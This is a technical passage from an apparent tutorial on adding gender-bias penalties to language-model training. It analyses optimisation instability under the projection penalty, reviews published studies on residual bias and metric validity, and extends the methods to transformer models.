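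Neural networks often cross this threshold without diverging. Cohen and colleagues trained a small image model with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. The largest curvature reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The parameters then began to oscillate and the loss rose, but the oscillation moved the model to a region with lower curvature, and training recovered. This cycle repeated while the loss fell over the long run. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) compares the effect to a constraint that the learning rate places on the curvature.

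Training with the projection penalty cannot recover in this way. With B fixed, the penalty's curvature is 2λ everywhere, so the vectors have no flatter region to move to.

### What gradient clipping changes

The recipe of Merity and colleagues clips the gradient norm at 0.25 and uses a learning rate of 30, so a single step can move the model's parameters a combined distance of at most 7.5. This limit prevents divergence but not overshooting.

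Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, studied clipping with the same AWD-LSTM on the Penn Treebank. They found that, at a learning rate of 30, the curvature of the loss tends to be high where the gradient is large. Clipping shortens the steps in those places, so training can pass through them safely. They explain that without clipping, training diverges unless the learning rate is small, and their run without clipping used a rate of 2.

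The penalty lacks this pattern because its curvature is the same everywhere and its gradient is smallest near the target. Clipping therefore limits the step when a vector is far from the target but not when it is close, so the next full step moves the vector away again.

With λ = 1 and the earlier Penn Treebank estimates, ‖NB‖, the combined length of all the neutral words' gender components, starts near 10. The penalty's gradient has length 2λ‖NB‖ = 20, so clipping applies, and the first step reduces ‖NB‖ by 7.5, to 2.5. The second step is also 7.5 long and overshoots to −5, where the minus sign means that every component has changed sign. The third step returns the value to 2.5, and it then keeps alternating between 2.5 and −5.

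These swings are small for any one word. Spread over 10,000 words, 7.5 comes to about 0.075 per word, while the vectors start at a length of about 1.15. In the first clipped step, "nurse" would move from −0.411 to −0.103 rather than to +24.3.

The greater damage is to language learning, because clipping shrinks the whole gradient, including the part that comes from the cross-entropy. Clipping makes that part 80 times smaller when the penalty's gradient has a norm of 20, and 20 to 40 times smaller during the later oscillation, when the norm is 5 to 10. A higher λ slows language learning further without removing gender any faster, because it cannot lengthen the clipped steps.

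### What weight averaging hides

Once validation perplexity has failed to improve for several epochs, Merity and colleagues' training procedure starts averaging the parameters over all later steps. The finished model uses this average.

Averaging the vectors largely cancels the oscillation. The mean of 2.5 and −5 is −1.25, so the unweighted penalty, ‖NB‖², is 1.6 for the averaged vectors, compared with a mean of 15.6 during training, when it alternates between 6.25 and 25. The recipe also varies the sequence length at random and scales the learning rate to match, so the step size varies and the average should come even closer to zero. The finished model could then have almost no gender in its neutral words even though training never settled.

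This is similar to what Cohen and colleagues found for unclipped gradient descent. They describe the average path of an oscillating optimiser as a smooth curve, along which the loss falls steadily. The observed training loss is the loss on that curve plus a contribution from the oscillation.

However, the other layers still train on vectors that keep changing sign, and averaging does not restore the signal those layers lost to clipping. A strong penalty might also keep validation perplexity from improving and so trigger averaging too early. Merity and colleagues warn that averaging is less effective when it starts too early.

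### Did the published runs overshoot?

The best weight is below the limit of 0.033 on two of the three corpora. On the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, μ was lowest at λ = 0.01, and the next weight tested, 0.1, is three times the limit. On CNN/Daily Mail, μ and perplexity were both lowest at λ = 0.5, which is fifteen times the limit.

The perplexities are harder to explain. If the penalty had weakened the language-modelling signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the Penn Treebank model at λ = 1 should have been clearly worse than the baseline, but its perplexity was almost the same. In the poster's sweep, λ = 100 would have weakened the signal by a factor of 2,000 or more. The chart shows perplexity staying below 75, which is very unlikely for a model trained that way unless the chart cuts off higher values.

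These calculations assume that the code used the formula in the paper, which adds up the squared components of all neutral words. If it used the average per word, the limit for the Penn Treebank would be 10,000/30, or about 333, and every published weight would be below it. Even at λ = 100, the penalty's gradient would start at only 0.2, too small to trigger clipping by itself. But λ = 1 would still be a strong penalty, because it would multiply each component by 0.994 per step. Over the roughly 330 steps of an epoch, that would remove about 86% of a component if no other gradient opposed it.

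An averaged penalty therefore fits the mild perplexities better than a summed one. Bordia and Bowman's slides do not show which they used, because they abbreviate the term to λ(N.B), without a square or a norm. The paper links to the code, where the line that computes the loss would show which version they ran. Anyone who implements the printed formula with these settings risks overshooting, but until someone checks that line, overshooting is a doubtful explanation of the published results.

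### Adaptive optimisers

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. If the penalty dominates a parameter's gradient, a tenfold increase in λ makes both the gradient and the running average ten times larger, so the step stays about the same.

Vectors can still oscillate under Adam, but the oscillation limits itself because larger swings produce larger gradients, which reduce the step size. Cohen and colleagues show that adaptive optimisers adjust to the local curvature in this way. Only the embeddings that the penalty acts on take smaller steps, so the LSTM layers can keep learning at their normal speed, whereas clipping with a single learning rate slows the whole model.

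Adam seems a reasonable choice for a penalised model, although Merity and colleagues chose plain gradient descent because earlier work had found it better than Adam for language modelling. Zheng and Kwok (2019), in *Blockwise Adaptivity*, trained the AWD-LSTM on WikiText-2 with both Adam and Nesterov's method, which uses one step size for all parameters. Over three runs, test perplexity averaged 65.40 with Adam and 65.75 with Nesterov's method, a gap too small to favour either one given how much perplexity varies between identical runs.

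### A subspace that moves

So far B has stayed fixed, but Bordia and Bowman recompute it at every iteration. This adds a source of instability that does not depend on the learning rate. The directions in B can turn suddenly when two singular values are close.

Suppose there are two defining pairs, with half-differences (1, 0) and (0, 0.99), and that k is 1. The singular values are 1 and 0.99, so B is the direction (1, 0). If training lengthens the second half-difference to 1.01, B becomes (0, 1). A 2% change in one pair has turned the direction by 90 degrees. For "nurse" at (−0.6, 0.5), the penalty now acts on the second component, 0.5, instead of the first, −0.6. The cross-entropy can then undo any reduction the penalty had made in the first component.

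Only the gap between the last singular value kept and the first one dropped matters. If k were 2 in this example, B would span the same plane before and after the change, so the penalty would be the same.

The gaps between singular values are small early in training. With 15 pairs of random vectors, drawn using Merity and colleagues' recipe, the singular values lie between about 0.66 and 0.97 and are on average 0.02 apart. Small updates can therefore change which directions the penalty acts on. If steps also overshoot, a vector moved far along one direction may stay there, because the penalty no longer acts on that direction once B has rotated.

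Small gaps between singular values cause even more instability if the gradient passes through the singular value decomposition, because the derivative of a singular vector contains terms divided by the difference between two squared singular values. For singular values of 1 and 0.99, this division multiplies those terms by about 50, and clipping then shrinks the rest of the gradient. This is another reason to treat B as a constant within each step.

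Researchers who track gender during training usually estimate it at saved checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues used the linear classifiers described earlier, taking each word's distance from the boundary as its gender component. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) also fits classifiers at successive checkpoints, in a Dutch version of BERT trained from scratch. A penalty could use the same approach, updating the classifier once per epoch. A classifier separates male from female words directly, so it does not depend on which singular value is largest.

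### Warning signs and remedies

A few extra measurements during training are enough to tell these problems apart. They should use the current vectors, because averaging can hide an oscillation.

| What to record | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted penalty at successive steps | It jumps up and down | Overshooting |
| Share of neutral words whose component changes sign at each step | Close to 100% | Overshooting |
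| Gradient lengths of the penalty and the cross-entropy before clipping | The penalty's gradient exceeds the clipping limit | Clipping weakens language learning |
| Angle between the current B and the B of an epoch ago | Large turns after the first few epochs | Moving subspace |
| Singular values on either side of the cutoff | Nearly equal | Moving subspace |
| Bias and perplexity for several seeds | Differences between seeds are as large as the effect of λ | Variation between runs |
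| Number of gendered words in the generated text | It falls as λ rises | Noisy bias scores |

Raising λ gradually from zero over the first epochs helps when the subspace has not yet formed, and it gives the model time to learn some language first. It does not prevent overshooting, because the final weight still has to be below 1/η. Updating B less often, or choosing k so that the cutoff falls in a wide gap, keeps the subspace steady.

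A lower learning rate prevents overshooting without changing the balance between the penalty and the cross-entropy, because that balance depends only on λ. But it slows all learning, and the models trained at a rate of 30 with clipping reached the best validation loss in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Dividing the penalty by the number of neutral words raises the limit on λ to a convenient range.

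The most reliable remedy is probably to take the penalty out of the gradient and apply it as a separate shrinkage step. After each ordinary update, the code replaces every component p with the value q that minimises

λq² + (q − p)²/(2η).

The solution is q = p/(1 + 2ηλ). The divisor is greater than 1 for any positive λ, so the component shrinks and never changes sign. At η = 30, the component of "nurse", which starts at −0.411, becomes −0.257 with λ = 0.01, −0.059 with λ = 0.1 and −0.007 with λ = 1.

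Clipping now applies only to the cross-entropy, so a strong penalty no longer weakens the language-modelling signal. However, λ no longer gives the exact trade-off between the cross-entropy and the penalty. Clipping shortens the cross-entropy's steps but not the shrinkage, so the penalty is effectively stronger whenever clipping is active. A sweep over λ is still necessary, but its largest weights no longer risk an oscillation caused by the penalty.

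## Checking what bias remains after training

After training, a model's word embeddings can have almost no component in the gender bias subspace, yet the model can still treat "nurse" as a female word. The penalty acts on only a few directions, taken from pairs such as "he" and "she", while the cross-entropy loss rewards the model for associating "nurse" with "she" in any other way. Bordia and Bowman thought it very likely that their debiased models still had significant bias, "just not bias that we can detect on this measure".

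### What a small projection leaves behind

Suppose word vectors have two coordinates. The first is the gender direction, with "he" at (1, 0) and "she" at (−1, 0). The second is high for words about care and low for words about machinery.

| Word | Original vector | Without the gender coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.4, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| caregiver | (−0.3, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| engineer | (0.4, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
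| mechanic | (0.3, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |

The care coordinate alone still sorts the four words into the same two groups, and later layers can learn from the training text that a high care value makes "she" more likely. The words also keep most of their similarities. The dot product of "nurse" and "caregiver" falls from 0.54 to 0.42, and that of "nurse" and "engineer" rises from −0.58 to −0.42.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for this effect in two published sets of debiased vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues produced one with their hard debiasing method. The other, GN-GloVe, is closer to the projection penalty because it debiases during training. Its loss collects gender information in a single coordinate, which users can then drop, and pushes the rest of each neutral word's vector towards a right angle with the gender direction.

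Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition. They labelled the remaining words male or female by their position in ordinary vectors, then tested whether they could still recover the labels from the debiased vectors. In one test, an algorithm split the 1,000 most strongly gendered words into two clusters without seeing the labels. In another, a nonlinear classifier learned from 1,000 labelled words and predicted the labels of 4,000 others. Guessing would score about 50% on either test. They also correlated each word's original bias with the share of male-labelled words among its nearest neighbours.

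| Test | Hard debiasing, before and after | GN-GloVe, ordinary GloVe and debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25%, 88.88% | 98.65%, 96.53% |
| Correlation with male neighbours, all words | 0.741, 0.686 | 0.773, 0.736 |
| Correlation with male neighbours, professions | 0.747, 0.606 | 0.820, 0.792 |

The clustering and classifier tests used only the most strongly gendered words, so their accuracies probably overstate how well one could classify an ordinary word. But stereotypes matter most for the strongly gendered words.

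A standard bias test can miss the bias that remains after training. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, takes a word's average cosine similarity to a list of male words, subtracts its average similarity to a list of female words, and compares the result between two groups of words, such as science and arts. If the lists contain only "he" and "she" and all vectors have length one, the difference for a word w is w·(he − she), which is its projection on the gender direction. A model trained to make that projection small will pass automatically. Gonen and Goldberg therefore used first names such as "John" and "Amy". In both sets of debiased vectors, male and female names still differed significantly in their associations with career versus family, mathematics versus arts, and science versus arts.

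Whether these leftovers count as bias is debatable. "Nurse" and "caregiver" should be similar because both relate to care, and a classifier that predicts their old labels may be relying only on that similarity. Gonen and Goldberg respond that harm often arises through such associations. A program trained on biased hiring decisions could favour men based on words associated with them, without ever using "he" or "she". For a language model, the classifier's accuracy indicates what information the later layers could use, but only the model's output can show whether they use it.

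### Removing more than one direction

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a more thorough removal called iterative null-space projection. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors and takes w, the direction the classifier relies on. It then replaces every vector x with

x − (w·x / w·w) w,

which has no component along w. The vectors now lie in the classifier's null space, where its output is the same for every word. A new classifier looks for whatever linear information is left, and the cycle repeats until no classifier beats guessing.

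In the example with four words, suppose the classifier's direction is the difference between the average male and average female vectors, (0.35, −0.65). The projection moves all four words onto a single line through zero, in the order "mechanic" (−0.07), "nurse" (−0.02), "caregiver" (0.02) and "engineer" (0.07). A single boundary can no longer separate the two groups, but a classifier with two boundaries still can, because the female words are near zero. The projection also removes nearly all the information about care and machinery from these vectors, though real vectors have hundreds of other coordinates that can hold it.

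Ravfogel and colleagues found the same pattern in real vectors. They labelled 7,500 words male and 7,500 female by their projection on the "he"–"she" line and ran 35 rounds of debiasing. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original bias and its neighbours' bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. They point out that "chemist" may still count as male by this measure only because other science words used to lean male.

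In one of their comparisons, removing ten directions that classifiers had learned lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from word pairs such as "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%. This is directly relevant to Bordia and Bowman's projection penalty, because its subspace also comes from word pairs and keeps only enough directions to cover half the variation among them.

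The choice of directions may matter more than their number. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the line between the two groups' averages hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection, and changes the other similarities less. The difference between the average vectors of stereotyped male and female words, as labelled using an unpenalised model, could likewise be added to B in a projection penalty. Nobody seems to have tested how much this would raise perplexity.

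Hiding gender from nonlinear classifiers as well damages the embeddings. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) compares several methods on GloVe vectors. After a linear method called LEACE was applied, a classifier still recovered gender 96.3% of the time. Existing nonlinear methods brought this down to 53 or 54%, but they also reduced agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.70 to between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.69 for LEACE.

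### A re-test on the Daily Mail

*Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, by Qian, Muaz and colleagues, comes closest to an independent test of the projection penalty. Their LSTM started from pretrained GloVe vectors, so the embeddings already contained gender information before the penalty was applied. They do not report the penalty weight they chose. They generated 10,000 documents of 500 words with each trained model.

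They used 223 pairs of gendered words, treated all other words as neutral, and measured bias in five ways:

- Raw co-occurrence is the absolute log ratio of a neutral word's count near male words to its count near female words, averaged over neutral words.
- Normalised co-occurrence is the same average after dividing each count by the total number of male or female words in the text. It is much like Bordia and Bowman's μ.
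- Embedding bias is the gap between an occupation's distance to a male word and its distance to the female counterpart.
- Gender after occupation uses prompts such as "The doctor is a" and takes the absolute log ratio of the probabilities of paired words such as "man" and "woman".
- Occupation after gender compares the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" and after "She is a".

The results below also cover the equalising loss described earlier, with weight λ, and training on gender-swapped text.

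| Model | Perplexity | Male words per female word | Raw co-occurrence | Normalised co-occurrence | Embedding bias | Gender after occupation | Occupation after gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117.8 | 1.415 | 0.531 | 0.282 | 0.528 | 1.447 | 97.8 |
| Projection penalty | 114.4 | 1.028 | 0.381 | 0.329 | 0.373 | 1.861 | 108.7 |
| Swapped text | 118.0 | 1.037 | 0.208 | 0.149 | 0.268 | 0.703 | 56.8 |
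| Equalising, λ = 0.01 | 118.6 | 1.445 | 0.492 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 0.111 | 9.3 |
| Equalising, λ = 0.1 | 118.7 | 1.463 | 0.459 | 0.208 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| Equalising, λ = 0.5 | 120.3 | 1.252 | 0.312 | 0.173 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 1.2 |
| Equalising, λ = 0.8 | 119.8 | 1.096 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.4 |
| Equalising, λ = 1 | 121.0 | 1.049 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 1.0 |
| Equalising, λ = 2 | 123.2 | 1.020 | 0.221 | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.5 |
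| Equalising, λ = 0.5, and swapped text | 118.0 | 1.012 | 0.205 | 0.145 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.2 |

The projection penalty lowered embedding bias and raw co-occurrence, but it raised normalised co-occurrence and both occupation measures. After prompts like "The doctor is a", one word in a pair was typically about 4.2 times as likely as the other without the penalty, and about 6.4 times as likely with it.

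The raw co-occurrence score probably fell because male and female words were better balanced overall. The baseline's output had 1.415 male words for every female one, so even a word with no leaning of its own would score ln 1.415, or 0.35. With the penalty, such a word would score 0.03, because female words appeared nearly as often as male ones. But individual words leaned further towards one gender than they did in the baseline's output.

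The printed formulas do not quite fit the reported numbers. With a ratio of 1.028, the raw and normalised scores should differ by at most 0.03, but they differ by 0.05. An average log ratio of 97.8 for occupation after gender would mean a factor of more than 10⁴², so the published figure is probably a sum over some of the terms. Comparisons between rows should still hold if the same code produced them all. Each row comes from one training run, so any single rise could be chance. The case against the penalty therefore depends on three measures moving the same way.

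### Changing the output or the training text

The equalising loss acts on predictions, wherever in the network the bias comes from. In the ratio of two probabilities, the normalising factor cancels. With e for a word's output embedding, h for the context vector and b for a constant added to each word's score, this leaves

log(P(actress)/P(actor)) = (e_actress − e_actor)·h + b_actress − b_actor.

The loss therefore shrinks the component of the context vector h along the line between "actress" and "actor". This limits how much gender information later layers can add back to h, which a projection penalty on the input embedding of "nurse" does not do.

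At λ = 0.01, paired words already had nearly equal probabilities after occupations, but raw co-occurrence was only 7% lower than in the baseline. A developer who tested only prompts like "The doctor is a" would stop at this weight and leave most of the bias in longer texts in place. Co-occurrence bias kept falling up to a weight of about 0.8 and then levelled off, whereas in Bordia and Bowman's sweeps it rose again.

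The model may also reach near-zero scores at large weights by giving "actress" and "actor" the same vector, which lowers the loss. It would then pass these tests because it no longer distinguishes the two words, and it could not sensibly continue "My mother said that". Qian and colleagues did not test prompts where the right answer is gendered. They suggest a version of the loss that would take context into account, and they note that word pairs cannot cover words such as "pregnant", which have no counterpart.

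Counterfactual data augmentation ("swapped text" in the table) adds a gender-swapped copy of the corpus, so that each occupation appears equally often with either gender. It does not change the loss. In the re-test it beat the projection penalty on all five bias measures and raised perplexity by only 0.1% over the baseline, but it doubled the amount of training text. Combining it with the equalising loss gave the lowest or joint lowest score on every bias measure.

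The re-test doesn't control for the possibility that doubling the text may itself have helped. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) includes such a control for small BERT-like models trained on about 100 million words. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence with a gendered word made the corpus 59% longer and clearly reduced bias on two stereotype benchmarks. Adding the same number of random duplicates reduced bias only slightly. Swapping slowed learning at first, but the model nearly caught up with the baseline, and runs with four random seeds gave similar curves.

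### Removing gender from a finished language model

van der Wal and colleagues applied null-space projection to the tied embeddings of their Wikipedia LSTM to find out whether gender in the embeddings causes bias further on. They measured bias with 276 sentence templates such as "A … is playing the guitar", filled in with "man", "woman" or an occupation. The score for "janitor" is the average amount by which the janitor sentence is closer to the "man" sentence than to the "woman" sentence, judging by the network's final state.

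They ran ten rounds on the fully trained model. Bias fell substantially, to just above 0.01 at its lowest, but rose gradually again after six rounds. They attribute this rise to noise once no linear gender information was left to find. Perplexity hardly changed for three rounds, began to worsen at the fourth and worsened further from the fifth. So finished vectors can be edited without disrupting the layers above them, provided the edit removes only a few directions.

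The same treatment worked much less well on the model after one epoch, although that model was less biased to begin with. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to gender being spread across many coordinates early in training. By the end, most of it sits in the single gender unit, so a few projections can remove it and leave the rest of the vector alone. They add that words about other social groups may be so much rarer that even a large model never concentrates the information this way, in which case removal would work less well for those groups. Similarly, a projection penalty applied from the first step may stop gender from concentrating and leave it too scattered for a later projection to remove.

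Male and female bias also responded differently, which an average over all occupations would have hidden. In the embeddings, the first round sharply reduced the female bias of occupations such as "nurse" and raised the average male bias of others. That fits a gender unit that mainly marks female words. In the sentence test, however, the first round reduced male bias more, and it took more than two rounds to reduce both. Van der Wal and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. Their comparison used four occupations on each side, all chosen for their strong bias, so it may not hold for occupations in general.

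### Does embedding bias predict biased behaviour?

This experiment is good evidence that embeddings can cause bias in the rest of a model, since changing them changed the result. It does not establish that a lower embedding score means a fairer model. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, tested that assumption across hundreds of trained models. They made word2vec and fastText vectors more or less biased by removing selected sentences from the training text, or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then used the vectors in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to or detect hate speech, and compared the vectors' WEAT scores with the systems' gaps in performance between groups.

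No relationship held across tasks, languages and types of vector. In the pronoun task, the correlation was moderate and positive for word2vec vectors but absent for fastText vectors. There was no overall correlation for hate speech detection in English, and one of the correlations for gender bias in Spanish was negative.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately left out methods that remove a gender subspace. They expected these methods to improve WEAT without any change in the applications, because Gonen and Goldberg had found that such methods hardly change a word's neighbours. The prediction is reasonable, and the re-test on the Daily Mail partly supports it, but they did not test it in their own experiments.

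Part of the disagreement comes from the mismatch between metrics described earlier. WEAT often compares words for mathematics and art, while the pronoun task is about occupations. When Katô and Miyao computed WEAT from the task's own occupations and pronouns, its correlation with bias in the task was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the usual word lists. Matching the words did little to improve the correlation in hate speech detection, where the values for gender ranged from −0.14 to 0.33. Vectors with a WEAT score of zero still produced an F-score gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes the same sensitivity in language models, where a measure that had correlated strongly with bias in a task showed almost no correlation (r² = 0.025) when the researchers computed it on a different dataset.

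Two recent studies of large models compared different things, so their results do not contradict each other. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of at least 0.94 between a model's gender bias in plain next-word prediction and its bias when answering a prompt. Both are forms of behaviour, and both were scored with the same measure on the same sentences, so the result does not show that a score taken from embeddings would predict behaviour. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared models' guesses about status with their decisions on applications. When made to guess, seven of eight models linked elite Chilean surnames to high status significantly more than common ones. But changing the surname on otherwise identical applications barely changed most models' decisions, and the strength of the association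 did not reliably predict the effect on decisions (r = 0.20, a very imprecise estimate with only eight models).

For choosing λ, correlations between models matter more than correlations between words. In van der Wal and colleagues' finished model, occupations with more gendered embeddings also tended to score as more biased in the sentence test, with a correlation of about 0.6. This helps in guessing which words to worry about, but using embedding bias to choose λ requires that a model with less gender in its embeddings also behaves less stereotypically than its neighbour in the sweep. The Daily Mail re-test is the most direct evidence on this for the projection penalty, and it suggests the opposite.

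### Checks to run

A low final penalty is therefore a sign that training did what the loss asked, and the bias has to be measured separately. These checks take little time next to the training runs, and each should cover several seeds with and without the penalty:

1. Count male and female words in the generated text, and report co-occurrence bias both raw and normalised.
2. Compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" after occupations, and of occupations after "he" and "she".
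3. Include prompts where the gender is clear, such as "My mother said that", to make sure the model still predicts "she".
4. Label stereotyped words by their bias in an unpenalised model, then try to recover the labels from the penalised embeddings with a linear and a nonlinear classifier, testing on words neither has seen.
5. Repeat the tests with names and gendered words that played no part in building the subspace.
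6. Report words that lean male and words that lean female separately.
7. Test the application itself. For a keyboard, that means the words it suggests after "the doctor said".

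## Applying embedding penalties to transformer models

Bordia and Bowman penalised an LSTM's input embeddings, where "nurse" has the same vector in every sentence. A transformer also starts from such vectors, so one can apply the same penalty to them. But each layer modifies the vector using the surrounding words, so by the top layer the vector for "nurse" depends on the sentence.

### When the vector depends on the sentence

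A transformer layer updates the vector at each position in two steps. An attention step adds information from other positions, then a small feed-forward network adds a further adjustment. In a next-word model, attention uses only the current position and earlier ones. The updated vector is called a hidden state, or contextual embedding.

In a transformer, a word's hidden state depends on its context, so whether it should be gender-neutral does too. The input embedding of "nurse" should carry no gender information, but its hidden state in "My brother is a nurse" should, because the model needs that information to continue with "he". A penalty on every hidden state of "nurse" would also penalize this correct information, so it should apply only in sentences that don't indicate the person's gender.

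The choice of layer also matters. If the penalty applies only to the input embeddings, later layers can add the female component back. If it applies only to the top layer, it does not directly constrain the hidden states used to predict a later pronoun. In "the nurse said that she", the model predicts "she" at the position of "that", where attention reads the hidden states of "nurse" from lower layers. The top-layer state of "nurse" helps to predict only the word directly after it.

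Hidden states change from layer to layer, so each penalised layer needs its own bias subspace. This can be estimated by averaging the hidden states of "he" and of "she" over many sentences and subtracting, but the result also reflects differences in the sentences where the two words occur. Suppose 80% of the sentences with "he" and 40% of those with "she" are about sport, and one coordinate is 1 in sentences about sport and 0 elsewhere. The averages then differ by 0.4 in that coordinate, and sport becomes part of the gender direction. Comparing each sentence with a copy in which the gendered words are swapped avoids this, because both versions have the same topic.

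According to Trhlik and colleagues, training BERT, a small model by current standards, takes more than 500 GPU-hours. Most researchers therefore fine-tune a pretrained model, continuing its training briefly on a smaller set of texts. Because a pretrained model already has word vectors, the penalty can again be balanced against a term that preserves the original vectors, as in the soft debiasing of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

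### The closest counterpart

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, fine-tuned five pretrained transformers with the loss

α Σ (v(a)·E(t, x))² + β Σ ‖E(w, x) − E₀(w, x)‖²

In the first sum, E(t, x) is the hidden state of a neutral word t, such as "doctor", in a sentence x. The vector v(a) is the average hidden state of a gendered word a, such as "she", in the same layer. The second sum measures how far hidden states have moved from their original values E₀. It covers every word and layer, but only in sentences that contain gendered words, so it limits changes to "doctor" in other sentences only indirectly, through the parameters that all sentences share.

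They searched for α and β between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose α = 0.2 for the penalty and β = 0.8 for the preservation term. Only the ratio of the two weights affects where the minimum lies, so this is the same as a penalty weight of 0.25 and a preservation weight of 1.

The first term penalises overlap with "he" and with "she" separately, whereas a projection penalty would penalise overlap with the difference between them. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, one for gender and one for whether the word refers to a person. Let "he" be (1, 1), "she" (−1, 1) and "doctor" (0.2, 0.8). A projection penalty would add 0.2², or 0.04. The dot products of "doctor" with "he" and "she" are 1.0 and 0.6, so Kaneko and Bollegala's term adds 1.0² + 0.6², or 1.36, of which 1.28 comes from the person coordinate. Minimising the term makes "doctor" less gendered but also less like a word for a person.

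For fine-tuning they extracted 11,023 sentences with feminine words, 42,489 with masculine words and 34,148 with stereotyped words from a news corpus. They measured bias with three gender tests from SEAT, which applies the WEAT to words placed in simple sentences. A score of zero means no measured association. To measure the cost, they averaged scores on five language-understanding tasks, such as sentiment classification and paraphrase detection. As a control, they repeated the procedure with neutral and gendered words drawn at random from the combined lists. These are the results when the penalty covered all layers:

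| Model | SEAT scores before | SEAT scores after | Task average before | Task average after | Task average, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04, 0.18, 0.81 | 0.68, −0.09, 0.60 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.21, 1.34, 1.01 | 0.51, 0.15, 0.02 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.30, 0.48, 1.12 | 0.16, 0.02, 0.18 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26, 0.31, 0.74 | 0.70, −0.83, −0.66 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
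| ELECTRA | 0.16, 0.46, 0.04 | 0.33, 0.10, 0.15 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT lost about 12 points on the tasks when fine-tuned to remove gender, and slightly more when fine-tuned with random words instead. The loss therefore probably comes from the fine-tuning and not from the removal of gender. Kaneko and Bollegala also suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning.

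The control also weakens one of the positive results. The test uses pairs of sentences in which the subject of one is an occupation and the subject of the other is a gendered word. Neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, so BERT should label each pair "neutral". The average probability of that label rose from 82.3% to 87.8% with the penalty, but the random words alone raised it to 85.8%. An earlier method, which removes the gender direction only from BERT's lowest layer, reached 85.5%.

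Their evidence favours penalising all layers. They averaged SEAT scores over the layers of each model and compared a penalty on all layers with one on only the first or only the last. Penalising all layers gave the score closest to zero in 11 of 15 comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny.

Like the WEAT, SEAT measures something close to what the loss minimises, and Kaneko and Bollegala tuned their settings on one of the three tests. A low score is therefore weak evidence of fairer behaviour. None of the five models predicts the next word, so these results also do not show the effect on perplexity.

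### Making hidden states alike

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, evaluated both perplexity and generated text. They trained two Transformer-XL models, which predict the next word and can use long contexts, one on 40 gigabytes of English news (WMT-19) and the other on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103). The models had about 708 million parameters, roughly 20 times as many as the AWD-LSTM on WikiText-2.

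They studied differences in sentiment. Given "My friend is a baker, and we", GPT-2 tends to write more positive continuations than when the friend is an accountant. They generated 1,000 continuations of each prompt and scored the sentiment of each from 0 to 1. Their bias measure is the gap between the two occupations in the share of texts scoring above a cutoff, averaged over all cutoffs. For this pair, GPT-2's bias was 0.13.

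Their penalty compares two versions of a text, one ending in an occupation such as "baker" and the other in a different occupation, such as "accountant". For each version, they average the hidden states of the last two layers at the final word. The penalty is λ times one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages. They chose late layers because these represent higher-level meaning, and found that averaging over too many layers made the difference too small to be useful.

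Unlike a projection penalty, which acts on a few directions, this penalty acts on every difference between the two hidden states. For vectors of length one, it equals half their squared distance. Suppose the states differ by 0.3 in a coordinate for sentiment and by 0.9 in one for subject matter. Subject matter then accounts for 0.81 of the squared distance of 0.90, so the penalty mostly removes information about the friend's job from the hidden states. Huang and colleagues anticipated this problem and also tried a narrower penalty, which passes both hidden states through a sentiment classifier and compares only the classifier's features.

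They first trained each model in the ordinary way, then trained the sentiment classifier on its hidden states. Finally, they continued training the model on texts that contain the listed words, adding the penalty to the cross-entropy. In the results for occupations below, "on topic" is the share of continuations whose sentence embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.4 with that of the prompt, and "names it" is the share that mention the occupation.

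| Penalty | λ | News: perplexity | On topic | Names it | Wikipedia: perplexity | On topic | Names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% | 18.9 | 40.3% | 24.3% |
| Hidden states | 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% | 18.4 | 24.4% | 3.7% |
| Hidden states | 10 | 17.8 | 7.3% | 2.2% | 18.5 | 24.0% | 3.1% |
| Hidden states | 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% | 18.4 | 23.7% | 3.9% |
| Sentiment features | 1 | | | | 18.4 | 32.4% | 11.9% |
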